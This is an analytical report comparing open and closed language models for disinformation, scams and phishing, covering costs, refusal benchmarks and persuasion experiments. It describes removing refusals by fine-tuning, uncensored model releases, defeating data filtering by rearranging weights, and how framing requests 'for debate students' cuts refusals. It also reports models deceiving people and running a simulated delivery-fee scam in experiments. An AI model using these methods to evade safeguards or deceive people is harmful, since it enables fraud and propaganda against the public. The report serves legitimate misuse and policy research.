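Running a model now costs far less than Musser assumed. AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI lowered the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% in July. OpenAI now lists that model's successor, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a post that takes 500 tokens of instructions and context and 40 tokens of output would cost $0.00007, about 1/140 of Musser's one cent.

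Open models cost about the same as closed ones. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4-Flash 0731* lists immediate use of that open model at $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, or about $0.00005 a post. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's own service charges off-peak prices of RMB 1 per million input tokens and RMB 4 per million output tokens for the newer V4.1 Flash. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is slightly more than OpenAI's price for Luna.

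Operators who want more privacy can rent a processor and run the model themselves. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) gives a rental price of €2.03 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Even at only one post a second, each post would cost less than a tenth of a euro cent. If 70% of the posts were usable, producing ten million usable ones would take 165 days and cost about €8,100. A chip that handled many requests at once would finish much sooner.

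Buying old hardware is another option. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated the computing needed for campaigns modelled on real disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake cases. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, had enough power for every campaign. The simulations assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri acknowledges that nobody had fully proved such models good enough for all of these tasks.

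The table below recalculates the ten-million-post example with the same wages and usable-output rates. The closed model is GPT-6 Luna, and the open model is DeepSeek V4-Flash at Doubleword's price for immediate use. The last column excludes human review.

| | 2023 values, human review | 2026 prices, human review | 2026 prices, full automation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human writers | $3,650,000 | $3,650,000 | $3,650,000 |
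| Closed model, no monitoring | $944,000 | $811,000 | $930 |
| Open model | $1,011,000 | $869,000 | $750 |
| Most that monitoring can add | $67,000 | $58,000 | nothing |

As long as people review the posts, cheaper tokens change little, because labour made up 86% of the cost of each output in the 2023 example. Better models could matter more. If 98% of the closed model's posts and 97% of the open model's were usable, monitoring could add only about $6,400 to the cost of the whole campaign.

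Full automation has a much larger effect. Musser thought in 2023 that most operators would still want a person to check the posts, though an operator who only wanted to distract people might not care about their quality. An operator can now have a second model discard the bad drafts, which should also cost a small fraction of a cent per draft. A closed model then needs to produce only about one usable post in 5,000 to cost less than human writers.

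Detection also becomes a much larger part of the closed model's cost. With a detection rate of 0.1% and a penalty of $6.84, bans would cost the automated operator about $91,000, nearly a hundred times as much as generating the text. An operator with no open alternative would still save about 97% compared with human writers. Deterring that operator completely would take a detection rate of about 4%, close to the level needed when people review the posts. But an operator with an open alternative would use the open model instead, for about $750.

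If a closed model and a fine-tuned open model are equally good and cost the same to run, the campaign size at which the open model becomes cheaper depends on the set-up cost, the penalty for being detected and the detection rate, but not on the price of tokens. That size would fall if an operator could use a ready-made open model without fine-tuning, or if strict identity checks made bans harder to get round. It would rise if software could open new accounts automatically, because this would reduce the penalty.

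### News articles and scams

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write false or misleading news articles and recorded the cost of each article. The average ranged from 0.13 cents for Grok 4.1 Fast to 4.34 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed models. The open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 averaged about 1.1 cents. At these prices, a fake local news publisher running 400 articles a day would spend between $16 and $520 a month on text.

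Huang and colleagues averaged costs only over articles the models completed without refusing, so an operator would pay somewhat more to cover the failures. They also had an AI agent with web search check the articles, at an average of 15 to 22 cents each. Fact-checking a fake article therefore costs several times to more than a hundred times as much as writing it, but a platform that identifies the network behind a site can remove it without checking each story.

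Phishing emails are cheap even when a model tailors them to the recipient. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) estimated that emails generated from a fixed prompt and details about particular users cost 0.2 to 0.4 cents each. This is probably an overestimate, because the price it uses for GPT-4o is the one *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* lists for the more expensive GPT-4 Turbo. Either way, just a few seconds of human labor at Musser's middle wage would cost as much.

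Many scams need a conversation as well as an opening message, and paying people to talk to victims has limited how many small thefts are worth attempting. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether models could do this work. Ten models played a seller offering free patio furniture and asked the buyer to pay a $70 delivery fee, or half of it, in advance. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. The instructions did not use the word "scam" or any tricks for getting past safeguards. Each model held 120 conversations with a second copy of itself, which played buyers ranging from credulous to guarded.

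The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment, but a real scammer would pay only for the seller's side. That side cost less than half a cent per payment with DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM, and about 13 cents with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which rarely got the buyer to pay. Half a cent pays for about three seconds of work at Musser's middle wage.

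These success rates are weak evidence of how often real people would pay, because Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable and told them they were in a simulation. But even if only one real buyer in a thousand paid $35, that would more than cover the cost of a thousand conversations with one of the four cheapest models, which is less than $5.

The results also suggest that a closed model's safeguards lower *p* in Musser's calculation. Four open models obtained payment in 77% to 87% of all their conversations, while the four closed models did so in 0% to 75%. Grok refused every time, and Claude Opus usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, so the operator got less usable work from both. If scammers saw the same difference, they would prefer an open model even if closed models were not monitored. However, each model played both buyer and seller, so a high rate may reflect a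 gullible buyer as much as a willing seller, and a scammer might get more out of the closed models with a different prompt.

### Distribution, quality and convenience

None of these calculations includes the cost of distribution, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably higher than the cost of writing. Musser acknowledges that it often is. Squire also left out the costs of the marketplace account, the listing and the means of moving the money.

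The cost model can include distribution as the same cost *d* for every post, whether a person or a language model wrote it. If *d* is $1, then at the 2023 midpoints a human-written post costs $1.36 and one from the unmonitored closed model costs $1.09. The saving from using the language model falls from 74% to 20%, and a fixed budget buys only a quarter more posts with it, rather than nearly four times as many. The choice between an open and a closed model does not change, because *d* is the same for both, but it matters even less to the operator. The $67,000 that monitoring could add would be about 0.6% of the campaign's total cost.

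*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on two survey experiments that estimated the cost of political persuasion by chatbot at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, although the traditional methods scaled better. A long conversation with a cheap model costs a few cents at most, so even free text would barely reduce the cost per voter. Nearly all of the $48 to $75 presumably goes on reaching people and on conversations that change nobody's mind.

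Musser's model also ignores differences in quality among usable posts, so it probably understates the value of AI to some operators. Human propagandists who write in a foreign language make odd mistakes, and many paste the same message repeatedly, which helps investigators find them. A language model can write fluent and varied posts at no extra cost.

Differences in quality could also make monitoring more effective. Suppose each post from the closed model is worth one cent more to the operator than one from the open model, perhaps because it is slightly more persuasive. Over ten million posts, the operator would accept another $100,000 in penalties before switching, which raises the limit from $67,000 to $167,000. The cost model is therefore most reliable for text that only has to be passable, such as filler for a fake news site, and less reliable for long private conversations, where slightly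 more convincing deception earns much more.

Operators may also care more about convenience than cost. Musser notes that Russian operations made little use of deepfakes for years after the technology appeared. Musser also notes that some Twitter accounts mistakenly posted ChatGPT's refusal messages in 2023, which suggests that their operators used the popular closed service carelessly. An official whose standing depends on the size of their department may not want to replace staff with software.

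A closed model's safeguards could deter some operators more than the formula suggests, because someone who won't spend an afternoon setting up an open model may give up after a refusal or a ban, even if switching would be cheap. In the cost model, this reluctance works like a fixed cost of using the open model. If an operator would pay $5,000 to avoid the trouble of switching, monitoring can add another $5,000 to the operator's costs before the operator switches. That is a small addition for a campaign of ten million posts, but it exceeds the $3,650 that human writers would cost for a campaign of 10,000 posts, so the operator of the smaller campaign would return to human writers before trying the open model. Monitoring may therefore deter small and casual operators more effectively than large and determined ones. It would deter fewer small and casual operators as hosting companies made open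 models as easy to use as closed ones.

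## Laboratory tests of safeguards and of small open models

An open model saves an operator money only if it does what the operator asks, and most developers train their open models to refuse some requests. Anyone who runs the model can undo much of that training or download a copy in which someone else has already done so. How much this helps a publisher of fake news depends on how often models refuse such work and whether developers can build in lasting protection.

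### How further training undoes refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. The developer then trains it to refuse certain requests. This later stage mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its underlying ability in place, so a model that refuses to write a phishing email still has the ability to write emails. Further training on examples of compliance can reverse the change with very little data, because the model has almost nothing new to learn.

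In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could break down the refusals of AI models, including a closed model they altered through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Closed models can therefore have this weakness too, although their owners can inspect the training examples and withdraw the service. The same year, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

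### A survey of uncensored models

Most misusers do not need to train a model, because hobbyists publish uncensored ones that anyone can download. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". By September 9, 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, and most of the repositories held one model. Releases accelerated through the second half of 2024, often after a major open model came out, and had slowed somewhat by summer 2025. The most common size was about eight billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card.

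The repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads between them, but a single ordinary model of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million alone. Downloads overstate the number of users, because someone who rents a new machine each week may download the same model each time. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes models made for interactive fiction. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that nobody has a comprehensive picture of what people do with open models on their own computers.

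Five accounts served 61% of the downloads of uncensored models, and 20 accounts served 86%. Hugging Face could make these models harder to find by acting against a few dozen people, but it could not remove copies already on users' machines.

Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and to five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its grades on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7% of the time. Size made little difference, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

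The study lists election disinformation among the harms its requests were based on, but reports compliance rates only for broader categories. The closest category is misinformation of the kind that European Union law covers, which included a request for a convincing news article claiming that the European Parliament had voted to ban renewable energy. The unaltered models complied with 30% of the requests in this category, but with practically none of the requests for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people. The altered models complied with more than 75% of the requests for harmful instructions.

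The 30% figure is based on only a handful of answers, because the test covered five unaltered models and very few misinformation requests. Still, it suggests that altering a model makes less difference to fake news than to fraud, because unaltered models refuse fake news requests less often. The requests were also unusually candid, since a real publisher would have no reason to tell the model that the vote never happened.

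### Attempts at lasting protection

Developers have tried two main ways of keeping an open model's safeguards working after release. One is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates a misuser's fine-tuning and adjusts the model until the simulated attack stops working. The inventors of these methods often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. Outside testers have found less resistance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the best result confirmed by other researchers is several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Ordinary refusal training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

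The alternative is to filter the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance* to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The resulting models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, roughly ten times as many as the best confirmed result for other methods. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents.

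*DETER* (2026) cites later experiments in which Rathi and Radford improved the method by filtering individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. This removed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to other knowledge, and it worked better in larger models. It still worked when some of the labels for what to remove were wrong, provided that the model had enough pretraining.

A test from October 2026 is less encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* came with a filtered and an unfiltered model, each with 6.9 billion parameters. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers rearranged the weights of each model without changing its answers, then fine-tuned the models on 1,172 examples about hazardous biology. After fine-tuning, the filtered model was 8.7 percentage points more accurate on a test of such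 knowledge with the rearrangement than without it. A different rearrangement lowered the unfiltered model's accuracy by 17.3 points. How readily a model learns dangerous material therefore depends partly on how its weights are arranged, and a developer cannot infer from clean training data alone that the model will resist fine-tuning.

Filtering also has a more basic limit. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without information about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. Nobody has properly tested whether such a model, given a search engine, would do as well at a complicated real task as one trained with that information. It might not, since human experts search better than novices.

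It is also unclear how much protection a safeguard provides if it withstands a few thousand steps of fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that fine-tuning on that scale may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting the training examples could be harder. That seems plausible for biology, where somebody has to know which laboratory details matter, but not for fake news, because newspapers publish examples of news writing every day.

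### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also tested how dangerous a determined misuser could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with skilled staff, specialised data and a computing budget of over a million dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while largely preserving its scores on general tests. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, using security puzzles.

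Even after this extra training, gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology it beat o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point, and still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored slightly higher than the leading open models on some tests, but Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added to the capabilities of open models. The results contributed to the decision to release it.

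The study also describes a failed attempt at filtering. OpenAI had cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half, but the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut this way. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than trying to remove all of it, so this result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity, two of the three extreme risks that OpenAI's safety framework tracked (the third was AI self-improvement). They did not test persuasion or deceptive writing. Their choice was reasonable for finding catastrophic uplift, but someone who wants to produce fake news does not need the million-dollar training in a specialist field, only a model that writes well and no longer refuses.

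### Why a developer can't filter out false news

Dangerous biology is described in a fairly distinct body of text, but writing a plausible false article takes the same abilities as writing a true one. Both require knowledge of how a news story opens, what a county commissioner does and how a spokesperson avoids a question.

The operator can supply the false part of a story, which may be a single sentence. Suppose the publisher of a fake local newspaper wants a story saying that a town's water supply has failed a safety test. The test never took place, so the model needs no secret knowledge of it. The publisher types in the claim, and the model adds the headline, the background and a worried resident. Every request of this kind supplies such a claim, which undermines filtering as the textbook did in biology.

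A developer might try to remove examples of deception, such as known propaganda and fake reviews, from the training data. This would probably achieve little, because filtering has worked poorly even against simple tendencies such as toxic language. A model that had never read propaganda would also be worse at helping people recognise it.

Refusal is the remaining safeguard. A model can refuse to write the water story only if something in the request reveals the deception, so the wording should strongly affect whether the model refuses.

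### How often models refuse deceptive writing

In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four leading models to argue against 80 claims, from "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup" to "The Earth is flat", using three kinds of manipulative argument: changing the subject to somebody else's wrongdoing, attacking the speaker, and bringing in something irrelevant. Kanke varied the stated purpose of the request and collected nearly 24,000 answers, which two other models graded. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only open model of the four.

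| Framing of the request | Claude Opus 4.7 refused | GPT-5.5 refused | Grok 4.3 refused | DeepSeek V4 Pro refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 38% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| For a political campaign | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |
| With a stated intent to manipulate | 66% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| As examples for debate students | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A request to deflect, with no trick named | 68% | 2% | 0% | 0.8% |

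The claim itself had little effect on refusals. The average refusal rate across all models and framings ranged only from 19% to 30% between the most and least acceptable claims, whereas changing the framing could move GPT-5.5 from refusing no requests to refusing all of them. The two cautious models reacted mainly to the user's stated purpose, which a deceiver can lie about.

When the models wrote examples for students, they named the trick in 89% to 99% of their answers. Kanke suggests that the owner of a closed model could search for such labels as a sign of possible misuse. The labels would not protect readers, since an operator could delete them before posting.

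Kanke's claims varied in truth and controversy, but few would do much damage if people believed them. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) used more harmful claims in *InfoOps Bench*. They collected claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments, kept those that would be most harmful if widely believed, and dropped any that fact-checking found to be true. They then asked 17 models to write content supporting each claim. The prompts did not mention disinformation or the claim's source. A model counted as complying if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse.

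Compliance ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B, a small open model. Claude Opus 5 wrote a post in 56% of cases but complied in only 13%, because it often weakened the claim or left it out. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 45%. DeepSeek's two open models complied in 62% and 67%. The Ministral models added harmful details of their own in more than 60% of their answers, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

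So the difference between closed and open models can be large even before anyone alters the open ones. It is largest for notorious claims that a model can recognise as propaganda. But Quelle and colleagues also found that many of the most resistant models were reluctant to write political posts in general, including those with harmless claims. Most of the Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to repeat well-founded criticism of China than comparable harmless claims. A high refusal rate may therefore reflect caution about a subject more than an ability to detect deception.

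Models almost never refuse to write less inflammatory falsehoods. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models write articles for a simulated web in support of 540 invented claims, each of which put a named thing in the wrong category. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of them, Claude Opus 5 refused three, and the other eight models refused none. Opus 5 thus wrote articles for more than 99% of the claims, though it had repeated only 13% of the state-linked claims at full strength. The instructions also differed between the two tests, so the harm in the claims may not explain the whole gap.

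Models are least likely to refuse requests that look like ordinary writing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that most of the open and closed models asked to edit or draft people's opinion posts refused about 1% of the time or less. The main exception was OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, which refused 8.9% of the editing requests. Some of the posts in the study contained hate speech. An operator who asks only for a livelier version of an existing post would probably see similar refusal rates.

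Biology is very different from news writing. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of prompts about biological research, including 92% of the benign ones. The open models Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused 0.6% and 0%, respectively. A company can sell a general assistant that refuses most questions about certain kinds of biology, because few customers ask them, but it could not sell one that refused most requests to rewrite an article. Closed access can therefore put a real obstacle in front of someone trying to make a biological weapon, though it also hinders honest biologists.

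Refusals also vary by type of deception. Grok refused every time in Squire's test of the furniture scam, but Grok 4.3 refused almost none of Kanke's requests for manipulative rhetoric. Although the two tests may have used different versions of Grok, the unaltered open models in Sokhansanj's survey showed a similar pattern, refusing to help with fraud far more often than with fake news. Developers seem to have put more effort into training models to refuse help with crimes that have identifiable victims.

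The operator in Musser's cost model would discard a refusal like any other unusable output, and breaks even when about 25% of outputs are usable. GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed that rate even on the state-linked claims, if its posts were otherwise good enough, while Claude Opus 5 would not exceed it on those claims. But the operator can choose the closed model that refuses least, and there are few refusals when no model recognises a claim as harmful.

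### A propaganda pipeline on a laptop

All these tests looked at separate requests. Someone running fake accounts also needs each account to stay in character across posts and to argue back when people disagree. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether four small models could do this without human help. Three were open models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google) and Mistral families. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser. Olejnik ran everything on a powerful laptop, according to his summary for King's College London, *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025).

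Olejnik wrote eight personas that combined a political position with a tone, such as far right, aggressive and sarcastic, or moderate, empathetic and motivational. Four models each played every persona in 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. For each discussion, the model replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had persuaded the original poster, so the second reply had to argue against a strong opponent. This produced 11,520 replies. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters per reply.

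A copy of Qwen3, running on the same laptop, graded the replies. It scored style, tone and political stance from 1 to 5, and the average of the three was the persona score. A second score measured how strongly a reply expressed the persona's ideology:

ideology score = 0.6 × match with the stated position + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker.

Match and intensity also ran from 1 to 5. The marker was 1 if the reply contained typical cues, such as nationalist themes for the far right, and 0 otherwise, so the highest possible score was 4.6.

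When shown the discussion, the grader gave the four models average persona scores between 3.9 and 4.2. Scores differed little between models and depended more on the design of the persona. Sarcastic and condescending personas were the hardest to sustain. When the models answered a counter-argument, their average ideology scores rose from 3.4–3.7 to 3.9–4.1, and the share of far-left and far-right personas' replies that the grader classed as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%. The models were worse at following simple instructions about length. When they answered original posts, at most a quarter of any model's replies came within 20% of the target length.

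None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, and Olejnik calculates from this that the true refusal rate is very probably below 0.026%. The figure applies only to requests like his. He asked the models for partisan opinions on debating topics, which is lawful and common writing, and did not ask them to state anything they could recognise as false. The test shows that small models will write opinions for a fake account. It did not test whether they would also write every lie the account's owner might want, although the results from Ministral suggest that some would.

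The scores may also be unreliable, because Qwen3 graded its own replies as well as those of the other three models, and no person checked the grades. The scoring may also reward caricature. A far-right character who mentions national identity and traditional authority in every reply would score well on ideology, but other forum users might find the character tiresome or obviously fake. Olejnik did not set out to measure persuasion, and nobody outside the experiment read the replies.

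Olejnik concludes that fully automated influence operations are already feasible on ordinary hardware. His experiment automated only the writing and the grading. A working operation would also need to remember what each account had said, decide when and where to post, open accounts and keep platforms from linking them. Olejnik describes these parts, most of which concern distribution, and expects that building them would mainly mean combining existing tools, but he did not build or test them. The experiment also provides no evidence that anyone was running such a system. In his summary, Olejnik thought it likely that many states were already experimenting, and that broader use could come as early as 2026.

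Olejnik concludes that restricting access to particular models will achieve little, since adequate ones are already public and an operator can swap one for another in an afternoon. The small differences between the four models support this, at least for short political comments in English. Olejnik also suggests that defenders look for accounts whose opinions and manner stay unnaturally constant across many conversations. This is promising, but Olejnik reports no comparable scores for human posters, and many real partisans repeat the same views in the same tone for years. An operator who learned of such a detector could also tell the model to occasionally vary its opinions and manner.

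## Experiments on how AI-written deception affects people

Researchers have tested AI-written text on tens of thousands of people to see whether it changes their minds, which Olejnik's scores can't show. A few have compared open with closed models. If an old open model misleads people about as well as the best closed one, a propagandist loses little by using it.

### Real propaganda against GPT-3

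Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, ran an early test on 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had exposed as covert propaganda, probably from campaigns aligned with Iran or Russia. One claimed that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack in Syria, and another that Saudi Arabia had promised money for the wall on the Mexican border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model, a sentence or two containing the main point. They also gave it three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic.

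Participants first said whether they agreed with the main claims of four of the articles, without reading anything about them. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and answered the same question. Agreement was 24.4% without reading an article, 47.4% after reading the original propaganda, and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version.

Among 1,000 people, about 244 would agree with the claim without reading an article. Reading a GPT-3 article would raise the number to 435, and reading the human propagandist's article would raise it to 474. Reading either article therefore makes a much larger difference than the choice of author, which affects only 39 people in 1,000. When a person discarded just the two GPT-3 articles out of 18 that missed the point, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 47.4% for the human-written propaganda. With better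 prompts and the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%.

These figures probably overstate lasting belief. Participants answered right after reading, when some may have just repeated the article's claims, and few Americans probably had firm views on Saudi funding for a border wall. But this affects the comparison between AI and human authors less, because it applies to both. By 2021, a model that is now outdated was already writing propaganda almost as effectively as professional propagandists.

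### Single messages from open and closed models

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides a direct comparison for posts and short articles. The researchers showed 25,982 American adults either no message or one message of 150 to 250 words on a policy issue. People wrote some of the messages and 24 language models wrote the rest. Most of the models were open, and the researchers gave those the same training in following instructions to separate the effects of model size from those of later training.

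A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Two small open models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, persuaded people about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best closed models. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. According to the best-fitting curve, a model with three trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

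The likely explanation is that a model gains little persuasiveness once it can reliably write coherent text that argues for the assigned side, as the leading models already could. The smallest models often failed at this, and it was the only measured feature that predicted how persuasive a model was. The experiment could have missed a difference of a point or two between particular models, and it tested policy arguments rather than lies. Still, it suggests that a publisher of fake local news has had access to a good enough open model since early 2024, one small enough to run on a gaming computer.

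### What makes a conversation persuasive

A chatbot can answer objections, so a better model has more chances to outperform a weaker one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model's size, its post-training (the training that follows pretraining), its instructions and the information it had about the participant.

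| Change | Effect on opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining, with the same post-training | +1.8 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| A "reward model" that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | +2.3 |
| The same method added to closed models | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) |
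| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 |

Among the models that companies had already post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. The older GPT-4o was roughly as persuasive as Grok 3, which probably took ten times as much compute to train. Personalisation, which many people fear most, had little effect. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found no significant benefit from having GPT-4 tailor single messages to each reader.

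Hackenburg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs on a laptop, moved opinion by about six points. They then trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, Llama drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect to about nine points, at least as large as that of the August 2024 GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on closed models.

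However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The small model therefore relied on a closed one to choose its words, and OpenAI could in principle have withdrawn access. An open reward model might work as well, but the researchers did not test one. An operator would also need tens of thousands of conversations with records of how far each person's opinion moved, and this data may be harder to get than the model.

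The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. Of 466,769 fact-checked claims, 81% were accurate, but instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered the accurate share of its claims from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, rather than the reason the methods persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

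Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that volume matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six closed models against people including champion debaters, who had researched the issues for about eight hours. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They lost their advantage over debaters who had received further coaching when the researchers made them write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before replying. Under these limits, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

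Olejnik's personas wrote replies of about that length, so the best closed models may lose much of their advantage on a forum or under a news story. They would still be very persuasive, since the slowed models matched coached champions, who were about twice as persuasive as ordinary paid workers had been in an earlier round. The study included no open models, so it doesn't show how far they trail in long conversations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ranks two open models with 32 billion parameters among the top performers, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the "voters" in that test were copies of another language model, so the result is weak evidence about people.

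### When the model argues for a falsehood

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested one closed and one open model on outright deception. Participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. In a chat window, a persuader urged them towards the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Participants knew the advice might be unhelpful.

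In the first experiment, participants without a persuader answered 70.2% of questions correctly, and accuracy fell by 15.1 percentage points when the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer. In a second experiment, the open DeepSeek v3 reduced accuracy by 17.5 points, from 75.3%. The experiments don't establish which model is the better deceiver, because the second quiz replaced forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracies. Claude won people over to wrong answers 10.3 points more often than human persuaders did, and DeepSeek did so 6.5 points more often on the questions both experiments shared. The second experiment shows that an open model could mislead people who had a financial reason to resist.

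Another experiment tested the effect of safeguards by comparing two versions of the same model. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. When arguing for the theory, a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards trained away increased belief by 13.6 points out of 100. The ordinary GPT-4o increased it by 11.9 points, which was not significantly different. Removing the safeguards made little difference because the ordinary version attempted the task in 97% of conversations.

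Later closed models differed much more. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro increased belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a closed model that resists this kind of misuse, but a deceiver can still use a more compliant model if one is available.

Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, which cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Some effect remained because the model could still select true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. An operator has no reason to give this instruction. The owner of a closed model could build it in, but anyone running an open model could remove it.

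### Scam messages

Phishing experiments measure actions as well as opinions. In 2023, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* reported that people clicked links in 30% to 44% of emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% of emails that people designed with an expert method. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that gathered information about each target and wrote the email without human help. The tool's emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12%. The experiment had only 101 participants across four groups, so the exact match between AI and experts is partly luck.

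Personal details appear to matter more in phishing than in politics. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* found AI-written emails less suspicious when they were more personal and when the sender seemed credible. That makes sense, since mentioning a real recent purchase gives the reader a reason to believe an email, while knowing the reader's age adds little to an argument about taxes.

Heiding and colleagues compared AI with human writers, not open models with closed ones. Small open models could probably write polished emails too, since that takes much less capability than a long debate. However, a click is only the first step towards a loss.

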